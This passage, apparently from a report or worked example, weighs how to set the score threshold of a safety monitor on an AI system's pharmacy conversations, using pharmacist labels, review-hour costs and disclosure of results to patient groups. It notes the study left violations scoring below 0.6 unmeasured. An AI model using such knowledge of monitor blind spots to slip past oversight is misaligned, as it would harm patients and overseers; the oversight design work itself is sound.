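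With the error rates from the start of this section, using the majority label from three independent pharmacists would require the second batch in about 44% of samples in World A, even without the second reading. But it would almost never lead to the wrong threshold, while relying on one pharmacist would do so about 80% of the time.

The study takes 167 hours, less than the 250 additional hours of review that the loose threshold requires every week. If a ten-minute review counts as one unit of loss, the study adds about 1,000 units. Avoiding the wrong threshold saves more than that in the first week, 1,185 units in World A or 4,800 in World B.

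The operator should publish the definition, the monitor's version, the dates, the sampling and decision rules, and how many conversations each pharmacist called a violation, harmless or uncertain, before and after the second reading. It can publish these votes anonymously in a table while keeping the conversations private. A patient group that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false positive can then use the table to work out which threshold it would have chosen. The report should also state that the study compared only two thresholds and did not measure how many violations score below 0.6.
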